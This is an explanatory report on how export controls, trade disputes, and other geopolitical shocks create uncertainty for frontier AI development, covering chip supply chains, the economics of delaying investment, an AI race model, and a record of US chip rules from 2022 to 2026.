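# Geopolitical shocks and policy change as sources of uncertainty in the path of AI development

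## What counts as a shock, and what in AI development it can change

Companies build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, by running calculations on tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The supply chain for these chips runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and China. Any of these governments can license, tax or stop what crosses its border, and a war can interrupt the supply. Governments also decide which foreign researchers may work in their countries' laboratories, where investors may put their money and, in some cases, who may use a finished model. AI development therefore depends partly on elections, trade talks and wars, which are hard to predict.

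A shock is an event from outside the ordinary course of research and business that changes the supply, price or permitted use of something AI development needs. Examples include a new export rule or a war that closes a shipping lane, but not a new training method, even one that surprises competitors. Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run models, mostly AI chips in data centres. Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the controls that matter for AI.

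### Speed, gap and access

An event can change how fast the most advanced AI work progresses, how large the gap is between the leading countries or companies, and who is allowed to build or use AI. People who say a chip ban slows AI may mean any of these, and one can change without the others.

In November 2026 BIS began to require a licence for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Buyers with a parent company based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Brazilian bank that wants its own AI servers now has to wait for a licence, so access has narrowed. American laboratories still train models as fast as before, and their lead over Chinese laboratories is unchanged, because the bank's chips were never going to China. However,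 BIS chose these countries because it thinks some chips sold there end up in China, and where that happens, the licence requirement also affects the American lead. A fire at a factory that supplied every laboratory equally would slow progress at the frontier without changing the laboratories' ranking.

### The inputs and who supplies them

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once, and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of the ones in data centres. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find that its American rivals AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap, though not by enough to shift the market, and put Nvidia's market value at $4.5 trillion in early 2026. They also find that the speed of Nvidia's best chips at 16-bit arithmetic,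 a format common in AI training, doubled every 1.43 years. A chip ban is effective because chips improve this quickly. If that rate continued, a buyer stuck with today's best chip would after three years own one about a quarter as fast as the newest. Three companies (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) sell most of the specialised software that chip designers in turn depend on.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Nvidia's leading data-centre chips, some of them on processes tailored to Nvidia. TSMC took roughly 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is even higher. Only Samsung and Intel compete with it at the leading edge. TSMC has started production in Arizona, but most of its advanced capacity remains in Taiwan. China's Huawei also appears to have relied on TSMC's factories. The House Select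 Committee on China, a committee of the US Congress that campaigns for tighter controls, alleges that Huawei used a front company to obtain millions of AI chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon, before packaging) from TSMC in 2023 and 2024.

A finished die still needs packaging and memory. Advanced packaging joins several dies and stacks of memory so closely that they behave almost like one chip, and TSMC does much of this work too. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Nvidia has used in data-centre chips since 2016. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Memory is a tighter constraint than one would expect with three suppliers, because a processor sits idle part of the time when its memory can't keep up. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory size and bandwidth double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than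 half the pace of 16-bit computing speed.

The tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain is lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. ASML also makes the older deep ultraviolet machines, as do Nikon and Canon of Japan. American firms are strong in other factory equipment, and China was a growing customer until the export controls took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), US exports of chipmaking equipment rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, and exports to China were $4.2 billion in 2024.

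Factories also use small amounts of gases and minerals that have few substitutes. China produces close to 99% of the world's primary gallium and is the dominant producer of germanium. Most helium comes from the United States and Qatar.

Many companies sell electricity, but nobody can ship it across an ocean, so the difficulty is getting enough of it at a particular site. A top AI chip now draws more than a kilowatt, so a hundred thousand of them draw over 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. Developers who build their own power plants face another supplier bottleneck, because three manufacturers (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi) supply most large gas turbines.

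Nobody has a reliable count of the people who can train a frontier model, and they work for a small number of employers. Governments affect them through visas and export law. In September 2025, President Trump put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B skilled-worker visa. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States counts as an export to that employee's country.

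Capital is plentiful worldwide, but investment in AI is concentrated in a few companies. Four American companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) are the largest operators of data centres, so a change in any one company's plans affects total investment. Governments can restrict investment as well as trade in goods. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2023 order by President Biden, followed by a Treasury rule in 2024, that restricts American investment in advanced chips and certain kinds of AI in China.

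That leaves legal permission, which only one authority in each jurisdiction can grant. A company without a licence can't get one by paying more, as it could with gas, so it has to wait, redesign its product or find a route the rule does not cover.

### How a US export licence works

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, and each entry shows where exporting the item requires a licence. Exports to some buyers or for some uses require one even when the item could otherwise be exported without a licence. If a licence is required, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides together with other government agencies.

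Officials decide each export license application under a stated policy. A presumption of denial means the applicant should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review means officials weigh the application on its facts. Moving from the first to the second can reopen a market without taking anything off the list of controlled items. According to the Federal Register (2026), the US government's journal of official rules, BIS made that switch in January 2026 for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents, and expected it to bring about 100 more applications a year. Sellers must certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order and that they will ship to China no more than half of what they ship for use in the United States. These conditions amount to an attempt to let the gap between the two countries change without slowing American work.

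The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people whom the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Listing is milder than a full ban, because sellers can still send them specified items with a licence and Americans may still buy from them. By mid-2024 the list held roughly 715 Chinese names, including Huawei, and that December BIS added 140 more entities, most of them Chinese. Its weakness is that it covers only the entities it names. The Congressional Research Service recounts that Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, BIS never listed the new owner's company, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers.

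The foreign direct product rule lets the US government control a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan and sells to a buyer in Malaysia. If someone abroad makes a product directly with American software, technology or essential factory equipment, the product can fall under US rules even when it contains no American parts, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. Since leading factories everywhere use American tools, the rule covers almost every advanced chip. BIS extended it to chips made for Huawei in 2020 and has widened it several times since. A covered chip stays covered after someone abroad builds it into a server.

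Washington can also use the foreign direct product rule to press its allies. FDD (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, describes a bill that would give allies, particularly Japan and the Netherlands, 150 days to show progress in tightening their own equipment controls before the Commerce Department stepped in under the rule. The rule's legal reach depends on the chokepoints, and much of it would disappear if Chinese or European firms could equip a leading factory without American tools.

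Renting chips is harder to control than selling them, because a rented chip never moves. Through remote access, a Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to any data centre it knows will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals the compute of about 570 chips at the performance ceiling BIS had set in January for case-by-case sales to China. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using third countries to get around existing restrictions.

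### Four distinctions

Some shocks affect AI development only by accident. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon stopped work. Others are tied to rivalry over the technology. China restricted sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 amid rising tension over semiconductor exports, as UA.News' *China extends US export restriction suspension until January 27* (2026) notes, and has since suspended the restrictions as part of a trade truce. Progress in AI probably affects the odds of measures that AI rivalry provokes, but not the odds of an earthquake or an unrelated war. A forecaster who predicts rapid progress and then adds a fixed yearly chance of new restrictions is ignoring that connection. Provoked measures are also easier to reverse, because the government that imposed them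 usually wants something in return.

When people have warning of an event, they can respond before it happens. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most countries. It had a comment period of 120 days, which The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025) called exceptionally long. Companies used the time to lobby against the rule, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. Huawei had earlier been warned of a cutoff due in September 2020, and it stockpiled chips from several suppliers beforehand, enough by one account to keep its network and server businesses going for up to two years. The November 2026 rule left no time for such preparation. BIS released it on a Monday and it took effect that Thursday, and companies had expected some of its provisions but not others,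 as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. US law allows BIS to issue export rules without advance notice or public comment. When a change is announced in advance, a study that counts from the date it takes effect will miss part of the response.

Doubt about whether a rule will apply can change what companies do even while the rule is not in force, so it is a separate cause from the rule itself. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended it in November 2025 as part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth controls, and in November 2026 extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 to match the trade truce. As of early December 2026 the rule is not in force, but major companies are already rewriting contracts to prepare for it, according to a former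 BIS official cited in The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

Companies can also be unsure what an existing rule has meant all along. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes guidance in which BIS once advised that a company supplying computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because it ships nothing to the user. BIS now says its October 2023 rule had already barred exports of chips to third countries to provide compute to Chinese companies, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports with some disbelief. A data-centre owner who relied on the earlier guidance in 2024 could reasonably wonder whether the business was ever lawful. Estimates of the cost of export controls will often combine the effect of the rules' text with the effect of such worries.

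Finally, shocks differ in whether people can calculate their probability (risk) or not (uncertainty). Taiwan has frequent earthquakes and long seismological records, so an insurer can put a price on a week's lost production at a factory. There is no such record for a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Specialists disagree about its probability and about which outcomes to consider, which could include customs inspections at sea, a full blockade, an invasion, or factories that survive but lose their foreign engineers and spare parts. Parties who cannot agree on the probabilities or the possible outcomes face deep uncertainty. Many policy questions fall somewhere between these cases. The main outcomes for the Affiliates Rule on 10 January 2027 are easy to list (it returns, BIS suspends it again, or BIS rewrites it), but two earlier suspensions provide little evidence for estimating their odds. The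 decision also depends on a few people's view of relations with Beijing. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that Trump himself suggested in November 2026 that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company to avoid a blow-up with China.

Different kinds of evidence help answer different questions about shocks and their effects on AI development. Economic and strategic theory gives reasons to expect companies and states to delay, stockpile, retaliate or race when they fear being cut off. Case records establish what happened and in what order, but not what would have happened otherwise, which statistical studies of firms and chip supplies try to estimate. Surveys and forecasting platforms record what informed people expect and, once a question closes, how far off they were. Researchers can use a numerical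 model to calculate how many months of delay an assumed shortage would cause, but most of the disagreement is then about the assumption. Scenario studies and policy games are poor for estimating probabilities but good for finding moves that nobody had considered. Spending by governments and companies on stockpiles, second suppliers and factories in safer places shows which dangers they take seriously enough to pay for.

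## What economic and strategic theory predicts

### The value of waiting

A company that builds a data centre can't recover most of the money if it changes its mind, but it can usually wait a year before building, and by then it may know more about the rules. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck) explains business investment largely through these two facts. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows that when a firm can postpone spending but can't undo it, the investment rule that business schools usually teach fails. That rule is to invest whenever the expected income, discounted to today's money, exceeds the cost. It leaves out the value of being able to wait for news, which a firm gives up by investing now and should count as part of the cost.

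In an invented example, a data centre costs 100 and needs a US export licence for its chips. It will be worth 150 if the licence stays in force for the year, which has a 60% chance, and 60 if Washington revokes it. Its expected value is 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 60 = 114, so building now brings an expected profit of 14. If the company waits a year and builds only if the licence is still in force, it has a 60% chance of making 50. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth 0.6 × 50 / 1.1 = 27.3 today, almost twice as much as building now.

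Uncertainty alone causes this delay. If the data centre were certain to be worth 114, building now would still earn 14, but waiting would earn only 14 / 1.1 = 12.7, so the company would build immediately.

In the uncertain case, waiting saves the company an expected loss of 16 (a 40% chance of losing 40) and costs it 2.7 because the profit arrives later, so waiting is better by 13.3. A higher payoff in the good case barely changes this. The company would still wait even if the data centre were worth 200 with a licence. Building now is profitable on average once the licence has a 44% chance of surviving, but it beats waiting only when that chance reaches about 90%. Many projects fall between those figures, and a sensible company would put them off even though they are profitable on average.

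Pindyck concludes that governments may encourage investment more effectively with stable, credible rules than with tax incentives. In the example, the company would build immediately only if a subsidy available both this year and next covered at least 29% of the cost.

A company gains from waiting a year only if it expects to be less uncertain by then. Otherwise it should build now. A rule with a decision date is therefore a better reason to pause than a general worry about relations between Washington and Beijing. The case for waiting also depends on how much of its investment the company could recover. Pindyck notes that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price, but an owner who could rent the chips to other customers might lose little. If the data centre were worth more than about 93 without its licence, the company would build immediately.

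Uncertainty about future supply can encourage firms to buy early. Suppose a Chinese laboratory can pay 100 for chips that are certain to be worth 114 to it, but the US government has only a 60% chance of still allowing the sale next year. Buying now is worth 14, while waiting is worth 7.6 at a 10% discount rate. The same uncertain licence can therefore lead a data-centre developer to delay investment and a chip buyer to stockpile, as Huawei did before it was cut off in 2020.

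Bloom (2009), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, studied what happens when many firms pause together, using 17 jumps in American stock-market volatility between 1962 and 2008, including those after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Industrial production fell by about 1% within four months of a jump, began to rebound from the seventh month and then overshot its earlier path. The response to a change in interest rates was slower and lasted two to three years. If AI investment follows this pattern, a licensing scare that ends well should delay data centres by months, and most of the lost construction should be made up later. A ban that stays in force would do longer-lasting damage.

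Bloom also suggests that governments may sometimes do better to decide quickly and occasionally be wrong than to deliberate for a long time. In his example, Congress was debating tax incentives for equipment and software in November 2001, and Federal Reserve officials named the outcome as a key uncertainty for investment. An attempt to encourage spending may therefore have delayed that spending.

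*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* estimates that a rise in US policy uncertainty as large as the one between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012 foreshadows a fall of about 6% in gross investment. The paper warns that the relationship is not necessarily causal, and weak economies also tend to produce fights over policy.

### When a rival is building too

AI companies have not behaved much like the company in the example. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025. That same year, the US government published and withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, then issued and suspended the Affiliates Rule.

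Competition may be part of the explanation. Pindyck makes an exception for firms that must invest quickly to get ahead of a competitor. In the example, the company builds at once if a year's delay would lose it customers worth more than 13.3 in today's money. Suppose there are two such companies, and those customers go to whichever builds first. Each company does better by building, whatever the other does. Both build and earn 14, although each would have earned 27.3 if both had waited.

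High total spending has other possible explanations. A data centre in Texas needs no export licence, so the largest projects avoided much of the turmoil. Uncertainty can also encourage investment, and Bloom lists bankruptcy among the reasons. Shareholders can lose no more than they put in but keep the gains if a gamble succeeds, so a wider range of outcomes can suit them. High spending is also compatible with policy uncertainty having held it back, since it might otherwise have been even higher.

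### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which taking fewer precautions improves a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

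A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They solved the model under three assumptions about what the teams know.

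- If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every team picks the same *s*. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and beating an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1.
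- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful.
- If everyone knows everything, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, *Δ*, matters. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. It would then get about *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. It stops trying when the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if its margin is larger than *e*.

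The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity usually increase the danger, as expected. More surprisingly, so does knowing more about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows nothing has to choose for the average case. But a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival just behind has a reason to cut corners. Complete openness can still be safer than private knowledge when skill and enmity are both low. And when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the danger, because the winner of a large field is rarely one of the weak teams that gamble.

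Export controls partly aim to increase the leader's margin, *Δ*, but they may also increase enmity, *e*. Suppose a margin of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.8. If controls widen the margin to 0.5 but raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to about 0.63. Nobody has measured these quantities for the United States and China, so the example shows only that a larger lead need not make the leader more careful.

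The results depend heavily on the assumption that more safety means less speed. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work at all. Few customers would choose an AI that deletes their files, so competition may enforce a minimum of care. This minimum would not cover dangers that appear only after a system is in wide use.

The model also assumes that the first team to finish takes everything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, partly because thieves could steal a finished model and with it much of the lead, and partly because the winner might lose control of what it built. In the paper's revised payoff table, a state gets 3 units whether it races alone or both sides hold back, so the remaining reason to race is fear that the other side will. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise finds conditions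 under which self-interest would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. Whether states face those conditions depends on how large the prize is and how likely a disaster is, and decision-makers disagree about both.

### Do export controls depend on when powerful AI arrives?

Much of the argument over American chip controls is about dates. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics written in early 2025, set out the disagreement. If very capable AI arrives within two or three years, controls could deny China the means to use it at scale. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own advanced chip industry by then, and the controls will mostly have cost American companies revenue and given China a reason to hurry.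 The full argument needs five premises:

1. Chips limit how much AI China can develop and run.
2. Controls keep most of the best chips out of China.
3. Very capable AI arrives before China can make comparable chips.
4. Being ahead at that point brings a lasting advantage.
5. Cutting China off makes it build its own industry sooner than it otherwise would.

The usual argument against the importance of chips is that people learn to use them more efficiently when they are scarce. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which seemed competitive with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had used H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls. Its engineers dedicated 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to managing communication between chips, which partly made up for the H800's slower connections.

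James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that reaching any given level of capability takes less compute over time, but pushing the frontier takes more. Efficiency therefore helps a laboratory with few chips follow the leaders, and a laboratory with many chips can use the same techniques. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem was the chip bans, never money.

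Controls can also be evaded, and ICLE points out that China has obtained restricted technology through other countries. Supporters can reply that a spy needs only one copy of a blueprint, whereas a frontier laboratory needs tens of thousands of chips and replacements every few years. Partial enforcement could therefore still greatly reduce the number of chips China obtains.

Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and a prominent supporter of controls, suggested 2026 or 2027. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by ICLE, guessed 2030 or a little later. He observed that company heads had been saying "two years" for a while and had their own incentives.

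However, one can support controls without being confident that capable AI will come early. Suppose controls bring a benefit *B* if capable AI comes before Chinese chips catch up, and a loss *C* if it comes after. Controls are then worth having when the probability that capable AI comes first exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the benefit is three times the loss, any probability above 25% is enough. The weakness of this argument is that controls may themselves make Chinese chips catch up sooner, which would lower that probability.

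The size of the benefit depends on whether a lead lasts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The paper argues against sacrificing safety rules for speed, but the figure counts equally against the expectation that controls will preserve a lead in models.

Lambert and the chip analyst Dylan Patel respond that a country that copied the best model would still need chips to use it throughout its economy and armed forces, because a trained model does very little until someone runs it on a large scale. ICLE also reports this argument. It is a stronger case for controls than one based on having the best model, but the advantage lasts only as long as the chip shortage.

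*Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank critical of broad controls, argues that export controls speed up China's own industry. In 2019 TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip in Taiwan. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better version there. ITIF adds that lost sales leave American companies with less to spend on research, and cites a $5.5 billion charge that Nvidia reported after one tightening of the controls.

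Restrictions changed where Huawei made its chips, but that example doesn't show how far China's industry would have come without them. Controls on chipmaking equipment have also held the industry back. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 without any extreme ultraviolet machines. But Gregory Allen, an export-control analyst quoted by ICLE, put its output in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when it had planned hundreds of thousands. As for revenue, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that American equipment makers replaced their lost Chinese sales within a few quarters.

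The technology writer Ben Thompson would keep the export controls on chipmaking equipment and drop those on finished chips. Chinese factories would struggle to advance, and Chinese AI companies would have less reason to buy from them. But China would immediately get much more compute, which people who expect powerful AI soon want to prevent. Thompson also worries that if China can't buy TSMC's best chips, it would lose less from a war that destroyed TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The chip controls do reduce that loss, but only partly as long as Chinese companies can still buy TSMC's older chips.

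A government could also switch between policies and suffer the drawbacks of each. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes American policy this way. The Trump administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 but put a 25% tariff on it, while Congress pushed for tighter rules. As a result, China gets some chips but can't rely on the supply.

Uncertainty can give investors a reason to wait. A private Chinese investor might put off building a chip factory for fear that Nvidia will return to the Chinese market and take the factory's customers. Beijing is more likely to pay for the factory anyway, because it worries about being cut off from foreign chips as well as about the return on its money.

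### What earlier controls suggest

The longest test of technology controls took place during the Cold War, when Western governments jointly restricted sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. After China entered the Korean War, it faced even stricter rules under a separate body, which became part of COCOM in 1957, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*.

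*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) finds that the Soviet Union got around export controls through smuggling, espionage and shipments via third countries. The list of controlled goods also kept growing, which made enforcement harder and gave supplier countries more reason to stop complying. The same pressure exists today. The Dutch company ASML, for example, made 29% of its sales in China in 2023.

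COCOM's record counts against the premise that controls keep technology out, since Lind and Mastanduno conclude that lack of access was not why the Soviet Union fell behind in computing. But it doesn't support the idea that controls backfire if they last long enough, because the Soviet Union had four decades to build a competitive computer industry and still fell behind.

In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a study for the Hoover Institution, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) think that attracting and managing talent probably matters more than export controls. They also see some of the Soviet Union's organisational problems in China. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) questions this comparison because the Soviet system was isolated and inefficient. SMIC's progress and DeepSeek's work with weakened chips suggest that China makes better use of the technology it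 can get, so a long embargo is more likely to produce a serious competitor than it was with the Soviet Union.

Satellite navigation is a closer precedent for the backfire argument. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Russia, China and even Europe, an ally of Washington for decades, together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Fear of being cut off was enough to prompt this spending, so Washington may not be able to stop China's drive for its own chips just by relaxing the controls.

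The encryption controls of the 1990s failed more plainly. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to keep adversaries from communicating securely. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared working code, and American companies lobbied for permission to sell abroad. The government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. Even a delay of a few years, which supporters of chip controls could say is all they need, is hard to enforce with software because one leaked copy can supply everyone.

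AI chips are different because every additional chip has to be made in a factory. The precedent fits much better for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer has published such a model, no licence rule can recall the copies, though running the model for millions of users still takes a large number of chips.

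## Case record: American chip export rules, 2022 to 2026

Pindyck advised governments to keep their rules stable, but the United States has not done so with AI chips. Between October 2022 and November 2026, it tightened its export rules eight times and loosened them four times. All five changes under President Biden tightened the rules. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his officials loosened them four times and tightened them three times.

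The table dates each decision from its announcement or publication, which sometimes came before companies had to comply.

| Date | Decision | What changed | How long it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First round of controls | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | 12 months, then BIS widened it |
| 17 October 2023 | Second round | New performance measures, more equipment, more than 40 countries | 13 months, then BIS widened it |
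| 2 December 2024 | Third round | High-bandwidth memory, foreign-made equipment, over 140 new Entity List names | 6 weeks, then BIS amended it |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing, with caps for most countries | 4 months, then BIS dropped it unenforced |
| 16 January 2025 | Foundry due-diligence rule | Chip factories must check who designed an advanced chip | 22 months, then BIS tightened it |
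| April 2025 | H20 licence requirement | Nvidia needs a licence for its main chip for China | 3 months, then officials reversed it |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed | The government asks for 15% of the revenue | 5 months, until Trump allowed a better chip |
| 29 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Restrictions extend to firms at least half owned by listed parties | 6 weeks, then BIS suspended it |
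| November 2025 | B30A refused | No sales to China of a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip | No reversal by 4 December 2026 |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | Trump announces approval, with a 25% charge | 5 weeks, then BIS wrote it into a rule |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 licensing policy | Case-by-case review replaces a presumption of denial | No repeal by 4 December 2026 |
| 16 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for five more countries and for data centres serving Chinese firms | In force since 19 November |

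### Three rounds of tightening

The first round covered AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. It also limited how Americans could support advanced chipmaking in China, even in deals involving no American products, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

BIS required a licence only for chips that exceeded both of its limits, one on how fast a chip calculated and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections but kept the calculating speed to make the H800, which DeepSeek used.

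In October 2023, BIS replaced connection speed with a new measure, performance density, as described in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Performance density is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The new measure makes it harder for a seller to avoid the export limit by offering many small, powerful chips.

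Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP is about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have needed a licence. But it has fast memory, which helps run a trained model.

The second round also covered more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because BIS had seen Chinese buyers obtain chips through third countries. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), restricted more chipmaking tools, apparently to match controls that Japan and the Netherlands had introduced.

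The third round, in December 2024, focused on China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. Foreign-made goods usually fall under US rules only if at least a quarter of their content is American. For certain chipmaking equipment, BIS lowered that share to zero, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains. A South Korean or Singaporean machine with a single American part could need an American licence. BIS exempted equipment from allies with similar controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

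Six weeks later, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule for factories that make chips for other companies. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved the designer. The presumption makes it harder to order chips through a front company, as the House Select Committee alleges Huawei did at TSMC.

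### Reversals in 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule came out in the same week. It took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

BIS left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months and promised a replacement. Some parts of the rule repeated older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not tell whether those parts still applied. A company that ignored the whole rule risked violating the older guidance, but following it could mean turning away lawful business.

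By then the administration had tightened a different control, telling Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 would need a licence after all. Nvidia reported the $5.5 billion charge that ITIF cites. In July, officials told Nvidia they would grant the licences. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so lawyers questioned whether the government could collect the money.

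In November, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule. The administration refused Nvidia's request to sell Chinese companies the B30A, a chip from Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation. A year later, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that the administration had never agreed to any Blackwell sales to China.

In December 2025, Trump allowed sales of the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20, which the administration had blocked eight months earlier.

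BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a licensing policy on 15 January 2026. Besides the limits that protect American customers, the policy requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and buyers to screen their own customers. The government collects its 25% as an import tariff, which avoids the most obvious problem with the 15% arrangement. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia brings the chips into the United States, pays the tariff and then ships them to China.

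### Beijing's limits on buying permitted chips

Chinese companies bought few H20s after Washington allowed the sales, because Beijing discouraged the purchases. The same thing then happened with the H200 on a larger scale.

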